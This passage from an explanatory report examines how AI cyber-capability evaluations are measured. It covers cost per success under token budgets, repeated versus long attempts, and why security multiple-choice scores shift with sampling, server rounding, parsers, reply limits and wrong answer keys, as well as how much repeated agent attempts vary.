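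In the second challenge, successful attempts cost $7.15 on average. Most of the money went on failed attempts that continued towards the 1,000-turn limit, so the limit affects the cost per success. The invented figures below are for 100 attempts at one task. For simplicity, each new success comes just as the attempt reaches the limit in that row.

| Limit per attempt | Successes | Total cost | Cost per success |
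|---|---|---|---|
| $1 | 2 | $100 | $50 |
| $5 | 20 | $492 | $25 |
| $20 | 25 | $1,692 | $68 |
| $50 | 26 | $3,942 | $152 |

With a limit of $1 per attempt, the tester pays for 100 attempts and abandons nearly all of them too early. Raising the limit to $5 adds 18 successes for another $392, about $22 each, which lowers the average cost per success. Raising it to $20 adds only five more, at $240 each, because most of the attempts still running have gone wrong and will never recover. The average falls as long as an extra success costs less than the current average, and rises after that. AISI and Irregular found this fall and rise on their difficult challenges.

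AISI suggests choosing the budget at the bottom of this curve. That makes sense for an attacker who wants one success as cheaply as possible. It is less convincing as a way to measure what a model can do, since a tester who stopped at $5 here would miss 6 of the 26 successes. In a mixed collection of tasks, a budget chosen this way could miss the longest ones altogether.

The measure is also undefined when a model never succeeds, because calculating it would mean dividing by zero. Irregular asks testers to report how much they spent before giving up, since failing to solve a task after spending $10,000 means something very different from abandoning it after $2. Even then, zero successes is weaker evidence of inability than it looks, because a model with a true success rate of 1.7% on a challenge would fail all of 60 attempts about a third of the time.

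Averages over several tasks can mislead too. If a model succeeds in 10% of attempts at half the tasks and never at the others, and each attempt costs $10, the pooled figure is $200 per success. But a success costs an average of $100 on the first half, and no amount of spending produces one on the rest. The formula also assumes that the target allows another try. If a failed attack alerts the defenders and they close the hole, the attacker depends on the chance of success on the first attempt, however little a second would have cost.

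### One long attempt or several short ones

In AISI's example, one attempt at 50 million tokens succeeds 30% of the time. The same budget allows 25 attempts at 2 million tokens, each with a 5% success rate. If a task counts as solved when any of the 25 attempts succeeds, the score lies between 5%, when the model solves the same tasks every time, and 72%, when each attempt at every task has an independent 5% chance of success. Whether one long attempt or many short ones is better depends on whether the model fails through bad luck or because it needs longer attempts.

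The model needs longer attempts on The Last Ones. With a total budget of 100 million tokens, three attempts of 33 million each could in principle finish the chain, whereas ten attempts of 10 million would probably all fail.

McFadyen and colleagues compared one attempt at a task with ten attempts a tenth as long, using the same total number of tokens and counting the task as solved if any of the ten succeeded. They did not run this comparison on their security tasks.

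| Test | Total tokens | One long attempt | Any of ten short attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| TerminalBench (command-line work) | 10 million | 65.7% | 72.0% |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | 30 million | 67.3% | 70.1% |
| FrontierMath (12 hard mathematics problems) | 10 million | 62.5% | 65.3% |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 5 million | 41.7% | 60.6% |
| HealthBench (medical conversations) | 10 million | 50.1% | 78.4% |

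TerminalBench is the closest to a cyber task, since the model works through a command line and has to build on its earlier steps. Ten short attempts outperformed one long attempt on TerminalBench only once the total reached somewhere between 5 and 10 million tokens, compared with about 219,000 on Humanity's Last Exam. Newer models gained less from restarting, and on TerminalBench Claude Opus 4.6 did worse with ten short attempts than with one long one.

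Splitting a token budget into a few sessions can also work better than using one long session or many short ones. Liu, Mang and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents Slow Down*, gave the model Kimi K2.7 a shape-packing puzzle and a budget of 100 million tokens. Three sessions earned a higher rating than one or ten, with gaps that correspond to winning about 82% of comparisons against one session and 89% against ten.

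The researchers judge when to restart by comparing a longer session with independent attempts. The best of n independent attempts beats the best of m others with probability n/(n + m), because the best attempt overall is equally likely to be any of them. A session with twice as many tokens as another should therefore beat it at least two-thirds of the time. If it wins less often, the extra tokens would be better used in a new session. On the puzzle, Kimi K2.7 fell below this standard after 38 million tokens. The researchers say their rule predicts three sessions, but the rule as written rounds 100/38 down to two.

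They suggest that a model commits to an approach early and has trouble leaving it, so restarting lets it choose a better one. This could easily happen in a capture-the-flag task, where a model may spend hours on the wrong flaw. But the packing puzzle rewards gradual improvement, while a capture-the-flag task gives credit only for finding the flag, so the 38-million-token figure can't be used to decide when a cyber test should restart.

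### Capability or spending

If more tokens keep raising the score, a high score may reflect how much the tester spent more than how capable the model is. A model that scores 30% with 50 million tokens is not obviously better than one that scores 25% with 2 million, and a ranking that ignores the difference in tokens unfairly favors the first.

Attackers can spend money too, which justifies a large budget when a test is used to judge risk. AISI's average attempt cost $10, which a criminal group could easily afford, and falling prices make the same attempt cheaper every year. The budget should still have a limit, because a test that cost a million dollars per success would be little evidence of the risk from small criminal groups. Irregular proposes tying the limit to what the relevant attackers could afford.

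A larger token budget also doesn't help every model, because some can't turn extra tokens into solved tasks. In a joint international testing exercise, *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (2026), substantially more tokens barely improved one anonymous model's success rate, even though it hit its token limit on about 81% of the Cybench tasks it failed. An attempt that reaches the limit therefore didn't necessarily fail because of it.

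Comparing models fairly therefore requires giving each the same budget, as McFadyen and colleagues recommend, and preferably showing the whole curve of score against budget. The tester must still choose between equal tokens and equal money, since a Claude Fable 5.2 token costs 80 times as much as a GPT-6 Luna token. Readers often can't make either comparison from published scores. Of the 61 published sources that McFadyen and colleagues checked for scores on the tests they studied, 42 gave no token limit and 57 gave no cost limit.

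### Reasoning limits in question sets

Scores on question sets also depend on the budget, because most current models reason before they answer. If the limit cuts off a reply before the model gives its letter, the parser finds no answer and the harness records a 0. A higher limit can also give the model time to notice a mistake.

The effect varies widely between tests that need no computer environment. When McFadyen and colleagues raised the budget from 64,000 tokens to 5 million, scores rose by an average of 11.9 points on Humanity's Last Exam but only 0.3 points on HealthBench. Scores on an ordinary exam would rise by less than 11.9 points, because in this test the models could submit many answers and got credit if any was right. In half the runs, the models also received feedback on whether each answer was correct. McFadyen and colleagues removed the multiple-choice questions because a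 model with that feedback could try every letter.

Scores on single-answer questions probably level off at a much smaller token budget than scores on interactive tests. One study capped reasoning at 16,000 tokens per reply because earlier work had found that accuracy on Humanity's Last Exam peaks there. The study didn't test a security question set, but a question about a port number or a subnet mask should need far fewer tokens. Allowing the full 16,000 tokens on each of 2,000 questions would cost at most about $640 at Claude Opus 5.5's prices, compared with $41.80 for short reasoning. The same $640 would cover only 64 of AISI's $10 attempts, fewer than one for each of the 71 tasks.

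## How repeatable multiple-choice scores are

Comparing a recorded answer with the key gives the same result every time, but the model may answer the same question differently on another run, and the parser may fail to find the answer in the model's output. Sanz-Gómez and colleagues describe their question sets as a reproducible form of assessment, but that description fits only the comparison with the key.

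The most thorough evidence on security question sets comes from Berriche, Shalby and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent*. They tested ten models on eight sets totalling 48,662 questions, and changed parts of the procedure to see how scores changed. They didn't repeat full runs under identical settings, so most of the evidence on how much scores vary when nothing changes comes from outside security.

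### Random sampling

A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token. At a temperature setting of 1, it picks a token at random according to those probabilities. At temperature 0, it always picks the most likely token, which is called greedy decoding.

Suppose a model gives the correct letter a probability of 0.6 on one question and 0.4 on another, where one wrong letter has the remaining 0.6. At temperature 1, it gets the first question right in 60% of attempts and the second in 40%. At temperature 0 (greedy decoding), it always gets the first right and the second wrong. This removes the random variation, but the score measures something slightly different from the average score with sampling.

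In a large question set, most of the variation in individual answers cancels out in the total score. If a model answers 400 of 500 questions the same way every time and has an even chance of getting each of the other 100 right, the number of correct answers among those 100 has a standard deviation of √(100 × 0.5 × 0.5) = 5, or one percentage point of the total score. Yet about 50 answers will change between right and wrong from one run to the next.

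CyberMetric's paper specifies a temperature of 1, but its released software sets no temperature and in effect uses greedy decoding. Berriche and colleagues tested both settings on the same 500 questions. For the six of ten models that reliably answered in the expected format, scores differed by 3 points or less between the two settings. Sampling raised GPT-5.4's score by 0.2 points, or one question. It raised the score of Primus-Merged, a small model trained for security, from 17.2% to 57.2%. The reported totals imply that 237 questions changed from incorrect to correct, and 37 changed the other way. With greedy decoding, the model often continued the instructions instead of answering the question, and sampling often led it to an answer.

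Testers can't always choose temperature 0. GPT-5 doesn't let users set the temperature, according to *Validating Formal Specifications with LLM-generated Test Cases* (2025). *M-GATE* (2026), a paper on testing grammar and translation, notes that some reasoning models accept only their default temperature.

### Rounding at temperature zero

Even at temperature 0, a model can give different replies to the same question. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025), by Horace He of the AI company Thinking Machines, traces this to how servers group requests.

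Computers keep only a limited number of digits for each number in a model, so the result of a long addition depends on the order in which the numbers are added. If a computer keeps three digits, 1,000 + 4 rounds to 1,000, and adding another 4 gives 1,000 again. Adding the two 4s first gives 8, and 1,000 + 8 rounds to 1,010.

Repeating one matrix multiplication 1,000 times on a graphics processor (GPU) gives exactly the same result each time, and none of the calculations a language model normally uses to produce text depends on which of the GPU's cores finishes first. Horace He therefore rejects the common explanation that replies vary because the cores work at the same time and the order of addition depends on the order in which they finish.

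The order in which the server adds numbers depends on other people's requests, because it processes requests that arrive at about the same time as a batch. If the batch is large, each core can add a whole sum from start to finish. If the batch is small, some cores would have nothing to do, so the software splits each sum into parts, sends them to several cores and adds the partial results. This changes the order of addition and can change the rounding, so the number of other people using the server can slightly alter the probabilities that the model calculates for a question.

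These changes are too small to matter if the model gives B a probability of 0.95, but they can put C ahead if B has 0.4001 and C has 0.3999. Everything the model writes afterwards then builds on the new token. *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) measured the variation on several types of GPU and found it negligible for probabilities near 0 or 1 but significant between 0.2 and 0.8.

Horace He gave the open model Qwen3-235B the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature 0. It produced 80 different replies of 1,000 tokens each, and the most common one appeared only 78 times. Two replies picked at random would therefore match less than 8% of the time. All 1,000 replies were identical for the first 102 tokens, after which 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as Queens, New York, and 8 gave it as New York City.

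Both answers about Feynman's birthplace are correct, so a test could have given every reply the same score. *Non-Determinism of "Deterministic" LLM Settings* (2024) measures how often the raw text matches across runs and, separately, how often the extracted answer does. It ran five models ten times on eight tasks at temperature 0 and called the variation alarming. M-GATE's findings are more reassuring. The remaining variation at temperature 0 affected only the few items on which a model's top two answers were nearly tied, and it changed scores by less than the gaps between models that M-GATE advises readers to ignore.

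Multiple-choice scores are less repeatable when the model reasons before answering. If it writes 1,000 tokens of reasoning before giving a letter, many tokens can change between runs instead of one. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* reports that changing the batch size, the number of GPUs or the GPU version can alter replies even under greedy decoding, especially those of reasoning models. Different chains of reasoning can still end in the same letter, whereas in an interactive task a changed token may alter a command and everything that follows it.

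The remedy proposed by He is software that adds numbers in the same order whatever the batch size, even if this leaves part of the GPU idle. With it, all 1,000 replies about Feynman were identical. In a separate test with a smaller model, the standard software took 26 seconds to produce 1,000 replies of about 100 tokens, while the faster of two versions of the remedy took 42 seconds. The extra time matters little for a test that costs tens of dollars, but the tester has to control the server. Customers of a hosted model depend on the provider to install the software, and a different GPU or software version can still change the result.

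### The order of the options

A model that is unsure between two options may favour one because of its position, and *Large Language Models Sensitivity to The Order of Options in Multiple-Choice Questions* (2023) attributes order effects to this. Models also favour particular labels. *When Benchmarks are Targets* (2024) replaced A, B, C and D with rare symbols that have no natural order, and the models still preferred some symbols to others.

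Four answer options can appear in 24 orders, and a published question set uses just one for each question. *Changing Answer Order Can Decrease MMLU Accuracy* (2024) tested two random reorderings of MMLU, a general knowledge test with nearly 14,000 questions, because trying all 24 orders would have taken too long.

Option order had very little effect on scores in a more recent test. *Enhancing Clinical Multiple-Choice Questions Benchmarks with Knowledge Graph Guided Distractor Generation* (2025) shuffled the options in six sets of medical questions. Average accuracy changed by at most 0.32 points for DeepSeek V3 and 0.82 points for the much smaller Qwen 2.5-7B.

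A model's average score can stay nearly the same even when many of its answers change. Suppose that on 10% of the questions, a model chooses between two options by always picking the earlier one. If the correct option comes first in 60% of those questions, shuffling the options at random lowers the expected score by only one percentage point, but about half of the answers to those questions switch between right and wrong.

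Questions with several correct options may be more sensitive to option order. *SATA-BENCH* (2025), which consists of such questions, found that shuffling increased its measures of position bias for nearly every model. Of SecEval's 2,189 questions, 927 are of this kind. But none of the shuffling results above come from security questions, and Berriche and colleagues do not include option order among the 15 problems they list for security sets. The medical results suggest an effect of a point or less for ordinary single-answer questions, but confirming this for security questions would require shuffling a security set.

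### Prompts and parsers

The largest measured effects on scores in security question sets come from the prompt and the software around it. CyberMetric's released prompt asks for a reply in the form "ANSWER: X", where X stands for the chosen letter. Four of the ten models didn't handle this format correctly. Google's Gemma-4 copied the X itself in 404 of 500 replies and scored 4%. Foundation-Sec, a security-trained model, returned an empty reply 490 times and scored 1%. With a clearer instruction and a better way of reading the replies, Gemma-4 scored 95.2% and Foundation-Sec scored 85.2%.

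These failures suggest another explanation for Phi-3-mini's 5% score on the same test in Tihanyi and colleagues' paper. Berriche and colleagues found no recoverable answers in the replies that CyberMetric's parser rejected. Phi-3-mini may also have given no answer, in which case a better parser would not have helped.

A limit on reply length can be just as damaging. SecEval's software allows five tokens per reply, but the service that hosted GPT-5.4 for Berriche and colleagues requires a limit of at least 16, so it rejected all 2,189 requests. The harness stored the error messages as replies, the parser found a few matching letters in them, and GPT-5.4 scored 0.3%. With a limit of 16 tokens, it scored 81.4%.

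RedSage-Bench, a set of 30,000 questions released with the RedSage model, cut off each reply at the first line break. Qwen3.6 starts a new line while reasoning, before it answers, so it scored 0%. Without the cutoff, it scored 85.9%.

The RedSage-Bench software also scores each reply in three ways, without marking any as official. Exact match accepts only the bare answer, prefix match accepts a reply that begins with it, and pattern search looks for an answer letter in the text. In the table, these three scores for each model come from the same replies. The last column doesn't use written replies. Instead, the harness takes the answer option to which the model gives the highest probability.

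| Model | Exact match | Prefix match | Pattern search | Option probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 90.7% | 90.7% | 90.2% | not available |
| Qwen3.6 | 86.6% | 86.6% | 85.9% | 59.2% |
| Llama-3.3 | 61.3% | 85.8% | 85.1% | 84.8% |
| RedSage-Qwen3 | 10.8% | 86.0% | 85.3% | 84.2% |
| Primus-Merged | 0.3% | 80.0% | 79.0% | 73.8% |
| Gemma-4 | 2.1% | 45.6% | 45.7% | 86.6% |
| GPT-OSS | 0.1% | 0.1% | 25.5% | 26.7% |

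Scores for five of the ten models varied by no more than 2 points across the three ways of reading a reply, while scores for the other five varied by more than 24. Primus-Merged often gave the correct letter and then kept writing, which exact match counts as wrong. Even RedSage's own model scores 10.8% under exact match.

Scores also depend on how the harness counts replies that contain no readable answer. On one part of SECURE, another security test, Primus-Nemotron scored 100% on the replies with readable answers but only 9.4% across all the questions.

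A second language model can replace the parser that reads the replies. Berriche and colleagues used GPT-5.4 for this, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 gave the same verdict on 99.6% of the replies that both models judged. People then checked 120 deliberately difficult cases and found GPT-5.4 correct on 113. This method is a large improvement on exact match, but the same rounding differences can affect the second model, so scoring is no longer strictly deterministic.

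Reading replies more accurately and keeping prompts and settings consistent also changed how the models ranked. Nine of the ten models moved at least three places on at least one of the eight question sets.

### Option probabilities

Scoring by option probabilities involves no random sampling and no parser, so it should be the most repeatable method. However, its scores can be very different from those based on written replies. Gemma-4 scores 40.9 points higher with option probabilities, while Qwen3.6 scores 26.7 points lower. Qwen3.6 may score lower because this method skips the reasoning it normally does before answering.

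Agreement between two scoring methods doesn't guarantee a reliable score. GPT-OSS scored about 26% with both pattern search and option probabilities, little better than random guessing. With standardised settings and GPT-5.4 reading the replies, it scored between 80% and 91% on each of the five parts of RedSage-Bench.

Option probabilities are also unavailable for many of the models people most want to test. The services Berriche and colleagues used for GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 don't provide them.

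### Silent changes by the provider

A provider can change a hosted model without changing its name. Berriche and colleagues recorded the exact version of each open model, but for the two hosted models they could record only the name and the time of the run. They do not estimate how much such changes affect scores.

The provider's content filters can also affect scores. Berriche and colleagues turned them off for both hosted models so that the service wouldn't reject questions for their security content. A team that left them on could get a lower score from the same model, much as refusals lowered GPT-5.6 Sol's score on Cybench.

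### Wrong answer keys

Other questions besides CyberMetric's one on web servers also have wrong keys. To find them, Berriche and colleagues flagged 1,140 questions on which at least half of the models with readable answers chose the same answer, different from the key's. GPT-5.4 then checked 998 of these against authoritative sources. It judged the key right in 653 cases, only the key wrong in 238, and both the key and the models wrong in 16. The other 91 remained uncertain. People reviewed 50 of these judgments and confirmed 46.

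One of the faulty questions asks for the total length of an internet packet with a 20-byte header and 32 bytes of data. The key gives 60 bytes, but the correct answer is 52. Other questions are harder to settle, such as a SecEval question about the security implications of a web application that changes data through a type of request meant only for reading it. The key accepts two of the four options, but most models chose all four, and the checker concluded that the key had left out at least one defensible answer.

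The 238 wrong keys are 23.8% of the checked questions, but about 0.5% of all 48,662. The true share is probably higher than 0.5%, because this method misses a wrong key when the models' answers match it or are too divided. The method flagged no questions in the human-validated 500-question version of CyberMetric. Tihanyi and colleagues' estimate implies 200 to 300 faulty questions in the full 10,000-question version.

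The full set has enough faulty questions to affect comparisons between the best models. With greedy decoding, GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 0.8 points apart on the 500 validated questions. Faulty questions alone could produce a gap of that size on the full set.

### Questions seen in training

A model may also have seen the test's questions and answers during training, in which case it could score points without understanding them. Facts it learned from the public documents behind CyberMetric's questions are legitimate knowledge.

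Ovadia and colleagues checked their training data for overlap with the security tests they planned to use. The tests' questions, answers and instructions contained about 467,000 distinct short sequences of text, and the checks removed about 3.78% of the candidate training samples. This percentage doesn't measure the share of test questions that a model would have seen, but it suggests that overlap is common enough to matter for developers who don't look for it.

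*AICrypto* searched the web for each of its 135 multiple-choice questions and compared the wording with the top ten results. Most questions had no measurable overlap, and at most 12 reached the paper's threshold of 0.3. But the questions had been rewritten to avoid copying public text, so a search for matching words can't rule out that a model has seen the original version.

Contamination can make a score more repeatable. A model that has memorised an answer will usually give it a probability close to 1, so sampling and rounding will almost never change its choice.

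### What a second sweep can reveal

Running the question set again with the same settings shows the variation that comes from sampling, rounding and different chains of reasoning. The tester should compare the two runs question by question, because gains and losses cancel in the total. In *Validating Formal Specifications with LLM-generated Test Cases*, a software engineering study, GPT-5 wrote test cases for 43 requirements three times. The success rate stayed close to 96%, but only 33 of the requirements had the same number of valid test cases in all three runs.

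Repeating a test can't reveal a fault that affects every run. GPT-5.4 would have scored about 0.3% on SecEval however many times the team repeated the test, because the service would have rejected every request. Repetition also can't reveal a bias towards the first option, a confusing prompt, a wrong answer key or leaked questions.

To find these faults, the tester has to change the test or its scoring. Shuffling the options or rewording the instruction requires new replies. Applying another parser to stored replies uses no tokens. Counting the replies with no readable answer also uses none, and would have exposed the failures of Gemma-4 and Foundation-Sec on CyberMetric. But that count can miss problems. On another part of SECURE, Primus-Merged often repeated the list of options before discussing them, and the parser took the A at the start of the list as the model's answer. Someone had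 to read the replies to find the mistake.

Rerunning the question set months later may reveal that a hosted model has changed. Testers can see which answers changed only if they kept the old replies, and even then they can't be sure that an update caused the changes.

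## Why repeated attempts at the same task differ

In an interactive task, the model's commands determine what it reads next, so a small difference early in an attempt can leave it working with different information until the end. In a multiple-choice set, an unusual token can affect the rest of a reply, but it doesn't change the question or carry over to the next one.

### How one token changes an attempt

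Two attempts at a capture-the-flag task can start from the same prompt and still diverge, because the model chooses each command based on the outputs of earlier ones. If the model writes "Let me list the files" in one attempt and "Let me open the login page" in the other, the harness runs different commands and adds different outputs to the model's context. By the tenth command, the two attempts may be examining different parts of the system. The first difference can come from random sampling or, at temperature 0, from rounding on the server.

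*Agentic Security* (2026), a paper on AI tools for penetration testing (authorised attacks that look for weaknesses), gives an upper limit on how often two attempts can match. If a model picks one command 90% of the time and another 10% of the time, two attempts make the same choice with probability 0.9² + 0.1² = 0.82. Over 20 choices, about the number of tool calls GPT-5.5 averaged on Cybench, the chance that every choice matches is 0.82^20, or about 2%. A lower temperature makes each match more likely, but each extra decision still lowers the chance that the attempts match throughout.

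Attempts that take different paths can still end the same way, because feedback from the environment lets a model correct its mistakes. *Patch-to-PoC* (2026) tested an AI system that writes programs to trigger known flaws in the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system. At the higher of two reasoning settings, only 10.7% of its successes came from the first program it uploaded. Successful attempts took an average of 4.9 rounds of writing and uploading a program. The system could use error messages and failed tests to recover from a bad start, but a model answering a multiple-choice question gets no such feedback.

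The environment can also respond differently to the same command. Of the 100 kernel flaws in that study, 24 were race conditions, which appear only when two operations overlap in a particular way. The same program may trigger such a flaw on one run and not on the next. The system reproduced 29% of the race conditions and 64% of the other flaws. Timing alone may not explain this gap, because race conditions are also harder to reason about.

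### 60,000 attempts at coding tasks

The largest measurement of this variation comes from software engineering. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) ran each of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified ten times in each of 12 settings, for 60,000 attempts in all. Automated tests check whether the model has fixed the bug in each task.

They used three open models: Qwen3-32B; DeepSWE-preview, a version of Qwen3-32B trained for coding; and the larger Devstral-2. Each model ran in two harnesses (the paper calls them scaffolds): nano-agent, a minimal harness the researchers wrote, and R2E-Gym, which DeepSWE-preview's developers had used to train it. Each combination ran at the temperature the model's developers recommend and again at temperature 0. The table gives the mean score and the standard deviation across ten sweeps, in percentage points.

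| Model | Harness | Recommended temperature | Temperature 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | nano-agent | 16.4% ± 0.7 | 16.4% ± 1.2 |
| Qwen3-32B | R2E-Gym | 23.9% ± 1.4 | 22.3% ± 1.8 |
| DeepSWE-preview | nano-agent | 31.4% ± 1.0 | 20.4% ± 1.0 |
| DeepSWE-preview | R2E-Gym | 34.4% ± 1.5 | 19.2% ± 1.5 |
| Devstral-2 | nano-agent | 63.5% ± 1.1 | 63.8% ± 1.6 |
| Devstral-2 | R2E-Gym | 34.9% ± 1.5 | 35.4% ± 1.7 |

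The best of the ten sweeps scored 2.2 to 6.0 points higher than the worst, depending on the setting. With a standard deviation of 1.5 points per sweep, the difference between two sweeps of the same model has a standard deviation of about 2.1 points. A reported gain of two or three points from one sweep of each model may therefore be due to chance.

Temperature 0 didn't reduce the spread in any of the six rows, and in four the spread was larger. Ten sweeps give only a rough estimate of a standard deviation, so this doesn't prove that temperature 0 makes scores noisier. Temperature 0 also lowered DeepSWE-preview's score by 11 points in one harness and 15 in the other, so a tester who chose it for repeatability would have recorded lower scores without reducing the variation.

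Later tests of other models found similar variation. *PLE* (2026), an engineering test, ran Claude Opus 5.5 three times in each harness. The model's average score had a standard deviation of 0.3 to 1.8 points across the three runs, but its results on individual tasks varied widely. *WatchPoint* (2026), a web development test, ran the same model twice at temperature 0, with identical conditions for the first attempt at each task. The result changed between pass and fail on 113 of 980 tasks (11.5%).

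Bjarnason and colleagues also looked for the first token at which two attempts at the same task differ. The median position was within the first 1% of the interaction. For DeepSWE-preview in nano-agent, the median was token 5 at the recommended temperature and token 56 at temperature 0, so lowering the temperature to 0 delayed the split but did not prevent it.

In one pair of attempts at temperature 0, Qwen3-32B had to make Paginator, a component of the web framework Django that divides a long list into pages, easier to loop over. The two attempts were identical for 93 tokens. At token 94, one continued with "Let me search for the Paginator class" and the other with "Let me check the Django source code". The first attempt then searched a single file at a location the model had assumed, while the second searched a whole directory. The first found the right file but broke the program by inserting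 the new code in the wrong place. The second found the right place and passed.

This example shows how a change in wording can lead to a different command and different information, but not that the wording caused the failure, since the model could still have inserted the code correctly after the narrower search. A first difference in the first 1% of the interaction is also weak evidence of causation by itself, because many early differences are harmless changes in wording.

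Bjarnason and colleagues expect longer attempts to vary more, because a difference has more time to grow, but they didn't test this. Both of their harnesses kept the whole history of an attempt in the model's memory. AISI's long cyber attempts use software that condenses the history, and this study doesn't show whether condensing it increases or reduces the variation.

### Tasks the model sometimes solves

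Bjarnason and colleagues had ten attempts at every task, so they could estimate pass@5 and pass^5 by averaging over every possible group of five. If a model solves a task twice in ten attempts, 196 of the 252 possible groups contain at least one success. The task therefore scores 78% on pass@5 and 0% on pass^5, which requires all five attempts to succeed.

In R2E-Gym, DeepSWE-preview solved 34.4% of tasks on an average attempt (pass@1). In a typical set of five attempts, it solved 52.9% of tasks at least once (pass@5) and 15.5% every time (pass^5), so it solved 37% on some attempts but not others. If it had had the same 34.4% chance of solving every task, pass@5 would have been 88% and pass^5 about 0.5%. It therefore nearly always solved or nearly always failed most of the tasks, but its results on a large minority varied between attempts.

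The noise comes from tasks that the model solves only some of the time. If a model has success probability p on a task, the variance of one attempt is p × (1 − p), which is highest at p = 0.5 and zero when p is 0 or 1. The probability that two attempts have different outcomes is 2p × (1 − p). The last column below gives the standard deviation of one sweep of 40 tasks if every task had the same p.

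| Success probability | Chance that two attempts disagree | Standard deviation of a 40-task sweep |
|---|---|---|
| 0 or 1 | 0% | 0 points |
| 0.01 or 0.99 | 2% | 1.6 points |
| 0.1 or 0.9 | 18% | 4.7 points |
| 0.3 or 0.7 | 42% | 7.2 points |
| 0.5 | 50% | 7.9 points |

The noise in a test's scores changes as models improve. When a test is far too hard for a model, repeated runs all score near zero. The noise grows as models become able to solve more tasks some of the time, then shrinks as they come to solve them every time. An error bar measured on last year's model may therefore be much too wide or too narrow for this year's.

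*cua-speedrun* (2026) shows that repeated attempts can differ very little. GPT-6 Astra made five attempts at each of 50 tasks that involve operating a computer. It solved 42 tasks every time, failed 6 every time and solved the other 2 in four of the five attempts. It succeeded in 87.2% of attempts (pass@1) and solved 88.0% of tasks at least once (pass@5). The score from one run through all 50 tasks would have a standard deviation of about 1.1 percentage points, compared with 4.7 if the model had had an 87.2% chance of solving each task.

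Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 solve AISI's longest tasks almost every time, so repeating these tasks would add almost no information about either model.

### Intraclass correlation

Researchers can summarise how far results depend on the task and how far on luck with the intraclass correlation, or ICC. It is the share of the total variance in results that comes from differences between tasks:

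ICC = between-task variance / (between-task variance + within-task variance)

The within-task variance is the average of p × (1 − p) over tasks, and the between-task variance is the variance of p across tasks. A model that always solves half the tasks and never solves the rest has an ICC of 1, while a model with an even chance on every task has an ICC of 0, though both average 50%. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) makes a similar division and calls the two parts "prediction noise" and "data noise".

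Mustahsan, Lim and colleagues (2025), in *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations*, proposed the intraclass correlation coefficient (ICC) for tests of AI agents. They used all 165 validation questions from GAIA, which require several steps of reasoning and tool use, and a random 50 of the 824 questions in FRAMES, which require facts from several documents. Most models made 64 attempts at each question. Another model, o4-mini, judged the answers, and attempts that timed out after two minutes counted as wrong.

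The table shows their results for GPT-4o and GPT-5 with web search. The last column follows from the variances they published.

| Questions | Model | Accuracy | ICC | Chance that two attempts disagree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GAIA level 1 (easiest) | GPT-4o | 22.7% | 0.561 | 16% |
| GAIA level 1 (easiest) | GPT-5 | 62.3% | 0.774 | 11% |
| GAIA level 2 | GPT-4o | 23.2% | 0.662 | 12% |
| GAIA level 2 | GPT-5 | 54.2% | 0.745 | 13% |
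| GAIA level 3 (hardest) | GPT-4o | 6.6% | 0.304 | 9% |
| GAIA level 3 (hardest) | GPT-5 | 44.2% | 0.629 | 19% |
| FRAMES | GPT-4o | 63.5% | 0.735 | 13% |
| FRAMES | GPT-5 | 77.3% | 0.496 | 18% |

On GAIA level 3, GPT-5's repeated attempts disagreed twice as often as GPT-4o's, yet Mustahsan and colleagues conclude that GPT-5 is far more consistent because its ICC is about twice as high. GPT-4o's ICC was low because it failed nearly every question, so its results differed little between questions and its occasional successes made up most of a very small total variance. The ICC can show how well a test separates hard tasks from easy ones, but it is a poor measure of how predictable a model is.

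Mustahsan and colleagues also argue that a gain in accuracy is trustworthy only if the ICC improves too, but their own FRAMES results are a counterexample. GPT-5 scored 13.8 points higher than GPT-4o, with a lower ICC. With 64 attempts at each of 50 questions, random variation between attempts contributes a standard error of only about 0.7 points to that difference, so it can't explain GPT-5's higher accuracy on those questions.

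Estimates of the intraclass correlation (ICC) from a few attempts also tend to be too high. For GPT-4o on GAIA level 3, the estimate was 0.428 with two attempts per question and 0.304 with 64. The paper's formula uses the variance of the questions' average scores as the between-task variance, but an average of two attempts still varies a lot by chance. An estimate based on two attempts should first subtract the variance due to chance.

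### Repeated attempts at cyber tasks

GAIA, FRAMES and SWE-bench Verified contain no hacking tasks, but two studies from 2026 repeated many cyber tasks under nearly unchanged conditions. *Patch-to-PoC* ran its 100 kernel flaws twice at the higher reasoning setting. *MobileCybench* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether five AI agents could find and exploit weaknesses in 13 Android apps. It ran each of 250 combinations of agent, app, type of attacker and access to source code twice. The ICCs below are calculated from the counts, with the correction for two attempts.

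| Test | Repeated tasks | Both attempts succeeded | Only one succeeded | Neither succeeded | ICC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patch-to-PoC | 100 | 45 | 18 | 37 | 0.64 |
| MobileCybench | 250 | 47 | 30 | 173 | 0.68 |

The success rate on the kernel flaws fell only from 56% to 52%, but 18 individual results changed, with 11 flaws having a successful attempt only the first time and 7 only the second. In *MobileCybench*, 12% of the pairs disagreed. These rates are close to those for web development and for GAIA and FRAMES. Variation between attempts has therefore been measured in cyber tests, while the early split between tokens and the effect of temperature 0 are inferred from coding.

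A 40-task test with the same rates of disagreement would have a standard deviation of about 4 to 5 points per sweep. This is roughly three times what Bjarnason and colleagues found, mainly because SWE-bench Verified averages over 500 tasks.

Some of the disagreement in *MobileCybench* has other causes. In a minority of the 30 cases, the model provider had refused one of the attempts or the network settings had changed between attempts. The ICC of 0.68 also pools five agents, so part of the "between-task" variance comes from differences between agents.

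Results varied much more between attempts for some kinds of attack than for others. When the attacker had only an ordinary account on the app's server, the second attempt succeeded in 20 of the 22 cases where the first had. When the attacker had a malicious app on the victim's phone, the second attempt succeeded in 27 of 41 such cases. Zhang, Huang and colleagues attribute the difference to timing and setup on the phone. On the app wallabag, 19 of the 20 combinations that ever succeeded did so twice, compared with only one of eight on Nextcloud Talk.

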